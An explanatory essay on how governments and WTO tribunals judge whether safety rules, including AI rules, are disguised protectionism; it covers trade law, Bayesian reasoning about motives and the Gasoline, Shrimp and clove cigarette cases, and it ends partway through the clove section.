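# When Safety Rules Are Seen as Disguised Protectionism: Trade Disputes and AI Safety Cooperation

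## What counts as disguised protectionism

A measure is disguised protectionism when a government justifies it by safety or another public aim but it in fact serves to shield domestic firms from foreign competition. Exporters and their governments have made this charge against rules on food, tobacco, wildlife and privacy, and now make it against rules on artificial intelligence (AI). A government that believes the charge has little reason to copy the rule or sign a treaty based on it, even if the danger the rule addresses is real.

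Suppose a country requires every new car sold there to have a stronger roof, so that fewer people die when cars roll over. The rule applies to all sellers alike, and redesigning a model costs any manufacturer $50 million. A domestic manufacturer that sells 500,000 of its model in the country spends $100 per car on the redesign. A foreign manufacturer that sells 10,000 there spends $5,000 per car and may well stop exporting to that country. *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (Sykes 1999) describes the same mechanism for limits on car emissions, where a firm with few sales in a country has fewer cars over which to spread the cost and less practice in meeting the rule. Sykes does not call this protectionism if the rule doesn't discriminate and no less restrictive measure would clean the air equally well. The foreign manufacturer may disagree, partly over what "protectionism"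 means.

### Four charges under one name

A critic who calls the roof rule protectionist could mean that officials designed it to favour home firms. The evidence for this charge of intent would be something like internal memos, or a sudden official interest in roofs in the year that imports rose. The critic could instead mean that the rule favours home firms in effect, whatever the officials' intent, and the evidence for that would be sales figures and compliance costs. A third charge, of excess, is that the rule costs more than safety requires, because a cheaper roof or a simpler test would save the same lives. A fourth, of capture, is that manufacturers already producing strong roofs helped to choose the required strength and now profit from it, even though the minister sincerely wants fewer deaths.

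Effect is usually the easiest of these to show, but it proves the least. Farber and Hudec (1994), in *Free Trade and the Regulatory State*, point out that foreign producers often pay more to comply simply because of where they are or how much they sell. Governments sometimes intend that disadvantage, but it can also be an unwanted by-product. They argue that if a heavier burden on foreigners were enough to trigger strict scrutiny of a rule, governments would have to mount a major defence of almost everything they regulate. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, likewise finds that some governments' AI policies discriminate among foreign firms "with or without direct intent".

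Excess does not require bad intent either. Sykes defines "regulatory protectionism" as a cost disadvantage for foreign firms that either comes from discrimination or is not needed for a genuine public aim. Regulators can create one just by failing to notice how their rule affects trade. One of his examples is a rule that accepts only a type of airbag made domestically, when foreign types are cheaper and just as safe. Another concerns conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a rule. A country might send all products of some type to one laboratory, which quietly moves domestic goods to the front of the queue. The safety requirement itself could be entirely reasonable, so a critic who read only the requirement would miss the problem.

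Proof of intent also does not show that a rule is needlessly costly or that it helps domestic firms. A minister who privately hopes to help home carmakers can still pass a rule on car roofs that saves lives at the lowest possible cost. The rule can also fail to help those carmakers if foreign firms turn out to be better at making the roofs.

Intent and effect can be hard to separate. Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, imagines a country that produces all of its own pork but imports much of its beef. Producers cure both meats with a chemical that carries the same small cancer risk in each. The regulator bans the chemical in beef but not in pork. Domestic beef producers, who sell only at home, change their whole process once. Foreign producers absorb part of the cost of complying to stay competitive, and imports fall. The ban looks like protectionism,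 and may have been planned that way. But Sykes suggests that the beef ban may have passed only because much of its cost fell on foreigners, who have no political voice in the country, while the same ban for pork would have met organised resistance at home. In that case, the rule would exist because of whom it hurts, even if no official had foreigners in mind. There may also be an innocent explanation that an outsider has missed, such as people eating far less pork than beef.

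Capture is the hardest of the four charges to assess, because the same facts fit an honest rule. Cato Institute's *Regulatory Protectionism* describes how it could happen. Treaties now constrain tariffs and quotas, so domestic producers look for other protection from imports, and they find allies in campaigners who want stricter rules for their own reasons. The Cato Institute is an American think tank that argues for free trade, and its account is general rather than evidence about any particular rule. The commercial logic is sound, though, because a firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals gains from a rule that raises everyone's costs. But such a firm would support the roof rule whether or not stronger roofs saved anyone, so its support is poor evidence of whether the rule saves lives.

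Some evidence bears on more than one charge. Farber and Hudec note that a rule with almost no regulatory benefit tends to fail whether the test weighs its benefits against the harm to trade or looks for a protectionist motive. This seems right, since a safety rule that makes nobody safer gives people reason to suspect it has another purpose. But the lack of benefit doesn't prove that the purpose is protectionist. Sykes observes that governments spend very different sums per life saved in different areas, and they often do so for purely domestic reasons, such as which dangers have caught the public's attention.

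The accuser's motives deserve the same scrutiny. In the long dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States called the European Union's ban disguised protectionism, while the EU defended it as a sensible health measure. Hormone use was widespread on American farms, so the United States had exports to defend just as Europe had farmers to protect. The United States also has a commercial interest in digital rules. Aaronson reports that it runs a surplus in digital trade, with AI making up a large share of it, and that its trade officials have named foreign AI regulation as a possible distortion of trade. Canada and the EU, which also export AI, had reported no barriers to data or AI as of December 2023. The American complaint can still be correct even if it is self-interested, and the country that loses sales has the most reason to collect evidence.

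### The trade law behind the dispute

A tariff is a tax on imports. Everything else that hinders imports, from quotas (limits on quantity) to product rules, is a non-tariff barrier. When governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in the 1940s, tariffs and quotas were the main obstacles, so the treaty set ceilings on tariffs and generally prohibited quotas. Sykes recounts that the drafters expected governments under political pressure for protection to turn to domestic taxes and regulation instead, so they wrote rules for those too.

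Trade treaties let governments keep openly protective tariffs but forbid rules that protect in disguise, partly because disguised protection is more wasteful. If a country imports 10,000 cars and puts a $1,000 tariff on each, prices rise, domestic firms gain, and the treasury collects $10 million. If it instead imposes a useless requirement that adds $1,000 to the cost of each foreign car, domestic firms get the same protection, but the $10 million is spent on engineering that benefits nobody. Sykes adds that the protection hidden in a regulation is hard to measure, and negotiators find it easier to bargain over barriers they can quantify.

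The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT as an institution in 1995 and has 166 members, according to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025). The GATT's obligations remain in force within it. The central obligation for safety rules on goods is national treatment. It requires that imports receive treatment "no less favourable" than like domestic products under all laws that affect their sale and use, according to the text reproduced in the WTO's *Article III National Treatment on Internal Taxation and Regulation*.

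GATT Article XX then supplies the exceptions. A government may depart from its obligations for any of ten listed reasons, among them measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The Article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau, denies the exception if the government applies its measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries with the same conditions, or to "a disguised restriction on international trade". The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions* traces the chapeau to a session in October 1946, when Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg negotiators warned that governments often misused health clauses for "indirect protection" and asked for an express ban. The chapeau leaves its key terms undefined. It applies only once a measure has broken some other GATT obligation, so a rule that treats imports at least as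 well as similar domestic goods needs no exception.

Later agreements put more direct duties on regulators. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement) covers industrial and agricultural products. It governs technical regulations (mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or how it is made), voluntary standards, and conformity assessment. Governments must generally base their rules on relevant international standards. If a rule does not follow an international standard and could significantly affect trade, they must publish a draft early enough for other members to comment.

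Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement comes close to naming three of the four charges. It forbids governments to adopt technical regulations "with a view to or with the effect of" creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, which covers intent and effect. It also requires that a regulation not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve a legitimate aim, which covers excess. It does not address capture, so a safety rule that an industry lobbied for because it suits that industry is lawful if it passes the other tests.

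Food safety has its own WTO treaty, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement). It covers measures against additives, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, and against pests and diseases that animals and plants carry. The TBT Agreement does not apply to these measures. In its guide to the SPS Agreement, the WTO Secretariat asks how a country can make sure that its food is safe by its own standards, and how others can make sure that strict standards are not an excuse for protecting domestic producers. Under the agreement, a government may choose the level of safety it wants, but its measures must be based on scientific principles and, outside a limited exception, it may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence.

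The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) extends national treatment to services and the firms that supply them, but only in sectors where a member has accepted that duty. Farber and Hudec note that, in cases like the roof rule, identical treatment can still break the agreement if it shifts competition in favour of domestic suppliers, but a government is not responsible for disadvantages inherent in being foreign. The GATS has its own list of exceptions, with a chapeau much like the GATT's.

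It is not fully settled which of these agreements governs AI, because an AI system may reach its user inside a car or as a service over the internet. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists open problems, including whether AI fits under the TBT Agreement at all. Governments have nonetheless begun to notify AI rules to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement.

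Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a firm with a complaint must first persuade its own government to act. If consultations fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the dispute and issues a report. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, but in December 2019 it lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. Neither the panel nor the Appellate Body can strike down a national law. A government that loses should change its measure, and if it refuses, the winner can ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, typically with tariffs.

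### What AI safety cooperation consists of

International cooperation on AI safety is looser and mostly voluntary. Governments test advanced models together or share their results, chiefly through AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test such models and study their risks. They also discuss common ways to report incidents, so that countries can learn from one another's failures. Work on common standards is further along. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted 31 published AI standards and 36 more in development as of August 2024 at the joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Trade agreements have also begun to address AI safety, and the digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore provides for joint testing. Binding commitments are rare. The Council of Europe adopted the first in May 2024, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and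 the rule of law. Limits on development itself, such as a pause or a cap on the computing power used to train a model, would require far more of the countries that accepted them. They remain proposals, and were the subject of a public quarrel in September 2026. A country that suspects a commercial motive behind a mandatory product rule can take its case to a WTO panel, but no such tribunal exists for a joint test or a proposed pause.

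## Why outsiders cannot easily tell a safety rule from a protectionist one

A foreign government usually has to judge a safety rule long before any tribunal hears the case. It can read the rule, follow the public argument for it and work out who gains, but those facts often fit a sincere rule and a protectionist one equally well. In 2016, new French requirements on compostable bags led to plant-based bags from Asia decomposing on the way to France. Asia had supplied about 90% of such bags, according to Lam (2026), in *Backtracking Under Scrutiny*, and the rule raised suspicions of disguised protectionism. But a government that sincerely wanted compostable bags would also write a rule that favours them.

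### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

In 1976 the American economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body where he reviewed draft rules from other agencies. He had collected many examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. Yandle recounts in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew quite a lot. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared his office would get rid of those rules.

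Yandle named his explanation after two groups that support American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The Baptists give politicians an argument they can repeat in public, while the bootleggers have money at stake. The two groups don't have to meet or approve of each other, and an outsider who follows the public debate will mostly hear the Baptists. Yandle mentions an early example from Magna Carta, which protected London's weavers from competition by requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London dimensions.

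The bootleggers can also be ordinary firms that comply more cheaply than their rivals. Suppose a new safety test adds $2 to the cost of each domestic kettle and $10 to the cost of each foreign one, and the market price rises by $6. Domestic firms earn $4 more per kettle and foreign firms earn $4 less. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, after the title of a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. It works only if the rule costs rivals more, so domestic firms would lobby against the test if foreign kettles were cheaper to adapt.

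Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that scholars had by then applied his theory to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a regulator's review of the theory, calls the phenomenon universal and finds that the moral arguments that win can change dramatically between administrations. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a similar mixture in AI, where governments use regulation to promote national interests and companies sometimes try to capture the rules. If the pattern is universal, finding it behind a particular rule does little to show whether the Baptists are right.

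Yandle also offers an innocent explanation for wasteful rules. Regulators try to limit their own mistakes and the expense of enforcement, and simple rules that apply to everyone require fewer decisions and are easier to monitor. One of his examples is a requirement that petrochemical plants reduce emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. So a foreign firm that has to repeat an expensive test might be dealing with a protectionist, or with an official who finds it easier to have one procedure for everybody.

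### Why a government would hide protection in a rule

A useless requirement on imported cars wastes the money that a tariff would have collected. Sykes extends the comparison to quotas and subsidies. Suppose a country imports 100 kettles a year and wants to give its own manufacturers a $10 advantage on each one.

- A $10 tariff moves $1,000 from buyers to the treasury.
- A quota that raises the price by $10 leaves the $1,000 with whoever holds the right to import.
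- A $10 subsidy on each domestic kettle leaves the price alone, so buyers of imports keep the $1,000, though taxpayers have to fund the subsidy.
- A pointless requirement that costs foreign firms $10 per kettle destroys $1,000 worth of labour and materials.

All four policies also shift some production to domestic firms with higher costs, and all except the subsidy price some buyers out of the market. The extra $1,000 is in addition to these effects. Sykes illustrates the extra $1,000 with a rule that requires a foreign supplier to provide an agent to sit on a flagpole for an hour and cluck like a chicken for each unit sold. He argues that an unnecessary inspection has the same economic effect.

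Sykes adds two caveats that shrink the difference between a tariff and a useless rule without reversing it. First, some of the compliance cost may be income for someone. If the clucker earns $10 an hour and could only have earned $6 elsewhere, $400 of the $1,000 is a gain to cluckers and $600 is waste. Second, interest groups may spend money lobbying for a share of the tariff revenue, which wastes some of it too. But they would not rationally spend more than they expected to win, so lobbying is unlikely to use up the whole amount.

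The comparison only covers costs that don't improve safety. If the $10 test prevents $15 worth of burns per kettle, the country is better off with it, but the foreign manufacturer pays the same amount whether or not the test prevents burns. An exporter knows its compliance costs precisely but may know very little about the burns the test prevents.

A tariff would also raise revenue, but Sykes, like the GATT's drafters, expects governments to turn to regulation once a treaty limits their tariffs. Outsiders therefore have reason to be more suspicious of a rule that appears soon after a tariff cut, and researchers can test this prediction.

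### Whether governments replace tariffs with rules

Counting regulations before and after tariff cuts is a poor test for protectionism, because many regulations help trade. *Trade Policy Substitution* (Beverelli, Boffa and Keck, 2014) cites an estimate that nearly 40% of the product lines affected by non-tariff measures in one global database face measures that make trade easier. Researchers have therefore turned to specific trade concerns, which are complaints that one WTO member raises in committee about another's rule without starting a legal dispute. A concern at least shows that some exporter's government thought the rule was hindering trade.

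Beverelli and colleagues found that cutting tariffs in a sector made a country more likely to face a concern in that sector. This held in both developed and developing economies for measures on food safety and on animal and plant health, but only in developed economies for technical regulations. The study used only concerns about new measures and related them to earlier tariff cuts, since a rule that did not yet exist is unlikely to have caused the cut. It also controlled for permanent differences between sectors and countries, so that a sector that always attracts complaints could not produce the result by itself.

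The difference fits their model, a version of raising rivals' costs. When a tariff falls, domestic firms want stricter standards only if they can meet them more cheaply than foreign firms can. Firms in rich countries are more likely to have that advantage. In poorer countries, a strict technical standard may hurt domestic firms more than it hurts the importers they compete with, so the domestic firms have no reason to ask for it.

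Earlier studies reviewed by Beverelli and colleagues disagree about whether governments replace tariffs with non-tariff measures. In Colombia between 1985 and 1994, the two moved together, so the government was not simply swapping one for the other. But a comparison of 91 countries in the early 2000s found more non-tariff protection where tariffs were lower. The evidence from Turkey is more persuasive because Turkey's agreement with the European Union forced it to cut particular tariffs. Non-tariff measures then became more likely. However, most of these studies relied on data that mixed restrictive rules with helpful ones.

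Orefice (2015), in *Non-Tariff Measures, Specific Trade Concerns and Tariff Reduction*, studied pairs of countries from 1996 to 2010. A tariff cut that lowered the tariff-inclusive price by 10% was associated with a 0.18 percentage point increase in the probability of a trade concern about food, animal or plant health, and a 0.36 point increase for technical barriers. These increases are more significant than they look because concerns are rare. For technical barriers, the increase was larger when both countries were in the same income group, at 0.5 points between richer countries and 0.8 points between poorer ones. Orefice's explanation is that product rules hinder trade most when the two countries compete at a similar level of quality.

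However, Orefice's data suggest that much of this has nothing to do with new rules. If a 90% tariff already keeps foreign honey out of a country, a strict limit on antibiotic residues doesn't affect foreign beekeepers, because they weren't selling there anyway. If the tariff then falls to 17%, the same limit may become the main thing that keeps them out, and their government complains. Orefice tested this explanation and found that tariff cuts had a bigger effect where the tariff had started out high. For food and health measures, they had an effect only there.

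A dispute over honey shows how hard it is to infer motive from timing. In 2003 China complained about restrictions the EU had imposed on its honey because some of it contained chloramphenicol, a toxic antibiotic. Poland and Slovenia were about to join the EU, and would have to cut their tariffs on Chinese honey from 89% and 45%, respectively, to 17.3%. Orefice finds the timing suggestive, but thinks it would be extremely hard to show that the enlargement caused the restrictions. The antibiotic was a good reason for them with or without the enlargement.

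Beverelli and colleagues avoid the problem of old rules by looking only at new ones, but they still can't observe why a government adopted them. When tariffs fall, more foreign products arrive, some of them may be unsafe, and voters may reasonably ask for more regulation. Beverelli and colleagues accept that their result could reflect this demand as well as hidden protection. Orefice likewise says that the real motives behind the measures are beyond the paper's scope. In that study, tariff cuts were associated with more concerns about technical rules on human health and the environment, but not about those on labelling or quality. This pattern is consistent with governments hiding protection behind the aims that are hardest to argue against, but also with Orefice's own reading, that these rules obstruct exports the most.

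The data also come from complaints, and exporters complain about rules that are too strict. Staiger and Sykes (2009) point out in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation* that WTO disputes centre on excessive strictness, whereas existing economic models suggested a race to the bottom, in which trade leads governments to weaken their rules. A government that helped its manufacturers by relaxing a costly safety rule would rarely show up in a list of specific trade concerns. So these studies support the claim that tariff cuts lead to more friction over regulation, and give some support to the claim that governments respond with new rules, but they can't show what share of those rules is protectionist.

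### How much a piece of evidence should count

An observer who can't see the motive can still reason about it in terms of probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that a new piece of evidence calls for:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds here are the probability that the rule is protectionist divided by the probability that it is sincere. The prior odds are those before the observer sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the rule is protectionist, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rule is sincere.

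In an illustrative example, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new rule on kettles is protectionist, so the prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The observer then learns that the rule affects only foreign firms. The observer thinks this would be true of 80% of protectionist rules and 20% of sincere ones. A sincere rule might affect only foreign firms because no domestic firm makes the dangerous type of kettle. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to about 1.71, a probability of 63%.

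Next, the observer learns that the government accepts the results of foreign safety tests. Among rules like this one, the observer expects such acceptance with 10% of the protectionist rules and 60% of the sincere ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/6. The odds that the rule is protectionist fall to about 0.29, a probability of 22%. If the government had refused to accept foreign tests, the ratio would have been 90/40, and the probability would have risen from 63% to 79%. A refusal wouldn't settle the matter, because a sincere regulator may doubt foreign laboratories.

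The same arithmetic shows why some popular arguments are weak. If domestic manufacturers support 90% of protectionist rules and the 75% of sincere ones that happen to suit them, their support has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. It would raise the observer's estimate that a rule is protectionist from 30% to 34%. A government's tolerance of the same risk in another product, as in the beef and pork example, also has a ratio close to 1, because sincere regulators are often inconsistent too. Sykes finds such comparisons between industries largely unhelpful for identifying protectionist regulation.

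Observers can also easily count the same fact twice. If a rule affects only foreign firms, all its compliance costs fall on foreigners, so the second fact adds no evidence of protectionism. An observer who multiplied the odds of protectionism by 4 for each fact would put its probability at 87% instead of 63%.

### What a protectionist would not copy

Accepting foreign tests is reassuring in this example because a protectionist would lose something by doing it. Suppose that retesting keeps each new foreign kettle out of the shops for six months, and that this delay is worth $5 million to domestic firms. A sincere regulator who trusts the foreign laboratories loses almost nothing by dropping the retest, while a protectionist loses the $5 million, which may have been the whole point of the rule. Economists call this a costly signal. It can distinguish the two only if it costs the protectionist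 more.

An observer learns very little from features that any government can easily add to a rule. Any government can open its rule with a sentence about public health, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A feature that is normally hard for protectionists to adopt can also become weak evidence if governments find a way to fake it. For example, a government could announce that it accepts foreign test results and then never approve a foreign laboratory. If 55% of protectionist governments did this, and 60% of sincere governments made the announcement and meant it, an observer who had put the probability of protectionism at 63% would lower it only to 61%. It would then be sensible to ignore the announcement and wait to see which laboratories the government approves.

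Attaching more scientific evidence may not make a rule more credible, even though evidence takes work to produce and a protectionist may not have any. Lam tested how other governments react to evidence, using 50,599 draft measures that WTO members notified between 2010 and 2024 and counting the pages of evidence attached to each. Governments later modified 7.1% of the measures with no attached pages, 5.5% of those with one to ten, and 7.4% of those with more than ten. Lam interprets this to mean that both extremes attract suspicion, because a government that files nothing seems to have no case and one that files a huge bundle seems to be trying too hard.

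Lam also finds signs that padding a file helps protectionist measures avoid formal comments, at least at first. Lam treats a measure as likely to be protectionist when the country's imports and exports of the product are similar in size, because domestic firms then face serious foreign competition but are strong enough to lobby. For these measures, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a drop of about 0.3 percentage points in the chance of a formal comment in the EU's records. For other measures, it was associated with a rise of about 0.9 points. Lam suggests that protectionists file long technical documents so that review will take more work. If so, the length of a file is a signal that protectionists can copy.

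These results deserve some caution because a long document may just contain a long regulation, which gives other governments more to object to and its author more to revise. Page count also doesn't measure the quality of the science. The balance of imports and exports shows where a government might be tempted to protect an industry, not whether it did. Lam's data still support the narrower point that governments don't treat more paperwork as proof of good faith.

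### Mixed motives, hostile observers and insincere accusers

Many rules are both protectionist and sincere, but the odds model assumes that each is one or the other. Aaronson lists several reasons officials might distort trade in AI, including pressure from business leaders to limit foreign competitors, a wish to change another government's behaviour, a belief that only domestic suppliers can ensure local control, and national security. One official can have all of these reasons, and the officials who have to agree on a rule may each have a different one. When motives are mixed in this way, it is unclear what a 63% chance that "the rule is protectionist" would mean.

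It helps to consider the motive for each part of a rule separately. A government might have set a safety standard for kettles to prevent burns, but required imported kettles to be retested to protect domestic manufacturers. Its willingness to accept foreign tests would then be good evidence of why it required the retest, but much weaker evidence of why it set the standard. An observer could also ask whether the government would keep the rule if the rule no longer helped domestic firms. This question applies even when the motives are mixed, although outsiders will rarely learn the answer.

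A second difficulty is that observers start with different estimates of how likely protectionism is. In the example, an observer who starts at 30% drops to 22% after learning that the government accepts foreign tests. One who starts at 90% and accepts the same likelihoods drops only to 86%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and it would take several more costly signals to bring the second observer below 50%.

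A hostile observer probably won't accept the likelihoods either. If the observer thinks a clever protectionist would be just as likely as an honest regulator to make the concession, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the concession gives the observer no reason to change their mind. Lam quotes Chinese officials who noticed a similar suspicion in 2020. Some WTO members thought the detailed provisions and extensive supporting data in Chinese regulations might themselves be a trade barrier. China may have been hiding something in the detail or doing what other members are always asking for.

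Finally, a government may make the charge without believing it. An accusation of protectionism can please exporters at home or give the government something to trade away in a negotiation. Orefice notes that a country might complain about an old measure because its own producers have become less competitive and can no longer cope with it. Third countries should discount such complaints. If an exporter's government objects to 80% of protectionist rules and 70% of sincere ones, a neutral observer who thought a rule 30% likely to be protectionist should raise that estimate only to 33% after an objection. The accused government can't end such a complaint with better evidence, since the accuser may already agree with it in private. The evidence can still matter to a third country deciding whether to join the complaint or adopt the rule.

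## How trade tribunals test a safety rule for discrimination

Trade tribunals compare how a rule treats imports with how it treats similar domestic products, then ask whether the rule's aim can explain the difference. They rarely investigate why a government adopted the rule. A rule that fails the test may be protectionist, but the government may also have been careless, or have spared a domestic industry that would have opposed it.

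Suppose the country with the roof rule exempts pickup trucks. Domestic firms make nearly all the pickups sold there, and foreign firms make most of the ordinary cars. A WTO panel would decide whether pickups and cars compete closely enough to count as "like products", and whether the rule makes it harder for foreign firms to compete with domestic ones. If both are true, the panel would examine the reason for the exemption. The government has a good defence if pickups rarely roll over. If they roll over as often as cars do, the exemption allows preventable deaths while helping domestic firms, and the government will probably lose.

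The WTO's Appellate Body set out this test in *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012), its report on an American ban on flavoured cigarettes. It was interpreting Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, which applies national treatment to technical regulations.

### Which products to compare

Panels judge likeness by the products' physical characteristics, their uses, consumers' tastes and how customs officials classify them. In the cigarette case, the panel also gave weight to the rule's purpose of reducing youth smoking. The Appellate Body rejected that approach and held that likeness depends on how strongly the products compete. It reasoned that rules often have several aims, so a panel that based its comparison on one of them could reach an arbitrary result. Such a comparison could also leave out competing products that the government had chosen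 to spare. Under the panel's approach, the country with the roof rule could say that pickups serve a different regulatory purpose from cars, and a panel would never examine the exemption.

A product's danger still matters to likeness if it affects competition. In an earlier case about asbestos, the Appellate Body treated the cancer risk as one of the fibre's physical properties and as something that influences what manufacturers and their customers will buy.

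### Whether foreign sellers lose

The panel next asks whether the rule changes the conditions of competition in a way that harms imports. A rule that uses the same words for everyone can still drive imports out of the market, and one that mentions imports separately can leave them no worse off.

Higher costs for a foreign firm do not by themselves prove discrimination. The Dominican Republic required cigarette companies to post a bond, and Honduras complained that the bond cost more per cigarette for imports from Honduras. The Appellate Body rejected the claim because the importer had a smaller market share than two domestic producers and so spread the cost over fewer cigarettes. The same reasoning would help a government defend a roof rule with no exemptions.

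### Whether the aim explains the loss

Technical regulations distinguish between products, so some will hurt imports even if they aren't meant to protect domestic producers. The Appellate Body therefore held that Article 2.1 permits harm to imports if the harm "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". To decide this, a panel examines the rule's design, structure and application, and in particular whether the rule is even-handed, meaning that its legitimate aim fully explains its unequal effect on imports.

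The word "exclusively" makes this test hard to meet. If pickups roll over half as often as cars, safety may justify a weaker roof standard for pickups, but probably not a full exemption.

### The chapeau and Article 2.1

The GATT leads to a similar inquiry by a different route. Under its national treatment rule, a measure that worsens the competitive position of imports is a breach, whatever the reason for it. The government then has to justify the measure under an Article XX exception and satisfy that article's chapeau.

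The TBT Agreement, unlike the GATT, has no list of exceptions. The Appellate Body reasoned that the two treaties balance open trade and the right to regulate in much the same way, but that under the TBT Agreement tribunals have to find this balance within Article 2.1 itself. A legitimate aim can therefore prevent a breach of Article 2.1, whereas under the GATT it can only excuse one.

A government relying on Article XX must prove its defence, whereas under Article 2.1 the complaining government must first offer evidence that the rule harms imports and is not even-handed, and the regulating government must then answer it. The chapeau of Article XX concerns discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, so it can apply when a government favours one group of exporters over another. Article 2.1 compares products, although it too covers imports from different countries.

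A complainant can challenge the same measure under both sets of rules, since technical regulations are also subject to the GATT. Evidence that defeats a measure under one set is likely to defeat it under the other.

### Gasoline: a baseline for domestic refiners only

The Appellate Body applied the chapeau in its first ruling, in 1996. The United States had barred refiners from selling petrol that was dirtier than in 1990. Domestic refiners could use their own 1990 petrol as the baseline, but most foreign refiners had to use one fixed by law, which roughly matched the American average. Suppose the legal baseline for a pollutant was 100 units, and an American refiner and a Venezuelan one had both sold petrol with 120 units in 1990. The American refiner could stay at 120, but the Venezuelan one had to cut to 100.

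When Venezuela and Brazil complained, the United States replied that it could not reliably check foreign refineries' records. The Appellate Body accepted that the rule was related to conserving clean air, but found that its application failed the chapeau. American officials had not done enough to seek the two governments' help in checking the records. They had also considered what the fixed baseline would cost domestic refiners, but not what it would cost foreign ones.

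The difficulty of verifying foreign data could not justify treating foreign refiners differently, because the United States had done too little to solve it. This was true even though the difficulty was real and could have been the whole reason for the rule. In 1997 the United States changed the rule to let foreign refiners apply for their own baselines.

### Shrimp: the same ban, applied differently

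American law required shrimp trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, grids with an opening that lets sea turtles escape the net. A 1989 statute extended this policy abroad by banning shrimp from countries whose fishing harmed turtles, unless the United States certified that those countries protected turtles. Having to use the devices gave American shrimpers a commercial reason to want foreign boats held to the same standard, in addition to any concern for turtles.

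India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the ban to the WTO. According to the legal commentary *US–Shrimp*, the United States did not explicitly dispute that the ban broke the GATT's prohibition on import restrictions, and relied entirely on the exceptions in Article XX. In October 1998, the Appellate Body agreed that sea turtles are an exhaustible natural resource and that the statute was a reasonable way to conserve them. It ruled against the ban only because of how the United States applied it. The WTO report, *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, deals with "unjustifiable" and "arbitrary" discrimination under separate headings.

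Much of the unjustifiable discrimination lay in what the United States demanded of exporting countries. According to Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, a summary for law students, they had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States. A country that protected turtles in a different way could not qualify. The United States even refused shrimp from boats that used the right devices if the boats came from an uncertified country. Catching that shrimp had done no more harm to turtles than catching American shrimp, so conservation could not explain the refusal.

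The United States had also treated exporting countries differently. It had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four complainants. Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to introduce the devices, while the complainants had about four months.

The tribunal found arbitrary discrimination because certification was rigid and its procedures were poor. Officials granted or refused certification without a formal hearing, and countries they refused received no written reasons and could not appeal.

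The United States kept the statute and rewrote the guidelines for applying it. Malaysia challenged the new guidelines, and the Appellate Body upheld them in October 2001.

| | Version that failed in 1998 | Version upheld in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | A convention with countries in the Americas, but no serious talks with the complainants | Serious efforts to reach an agreement covering the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia |
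| What exporters had to do | Adopt essentially the same programme as the United States | Adopt a programme comparable in effectiveness |
| Turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries | Banned | Admitted, with proof of how the boat caught it |
| Procedure | No hearing, written reasons or appeal | Advance notice of a likely refusal, a chance to respond, written reasons and reconsideration |

Under the new guidelines, a country might qualify by closing its fishing grounds while turtles were nesting, if that saved as many turtles as the devices would. The United States gave up control over how other countries protected turtles, but the level of protection did not have to fall.

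Malaysia argued that the United States was required to conclude an agreement before imposing the ban. According to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), an American research and advocacy group, Malaysia warned of an "absurd situation" in which a country could offer to negotiate over its own standards, fail to reach agreement and then impose them anyway. The Appellate Body answered that requiring an agreement would give every negotiating partner a veto.

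Malaysia's objection was reasonable, since a large importer can negotiate without intending to change anything. But the new guidelines also let an exporter propose its own method of saving turtles, so the United States could no longer reject a country simply for having a different programme. Together, the requirement to negotiate and this new flexibility make it harder to believe that the ban was mainly meant to protect American shrimpers, who would have gained more from the old version.

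### Clove cigarettes: the exemption for menthol

In June 2009, the United States banned cigarettes with a "characterizing flavor", such as strawberry, chocolate or clove, but exempted menthol. A congressional committee said the ban was meant to remove flavours that appeal to young people. Indonesia, which made nearly all the clove cigarettes the United States imported, complained the following April.

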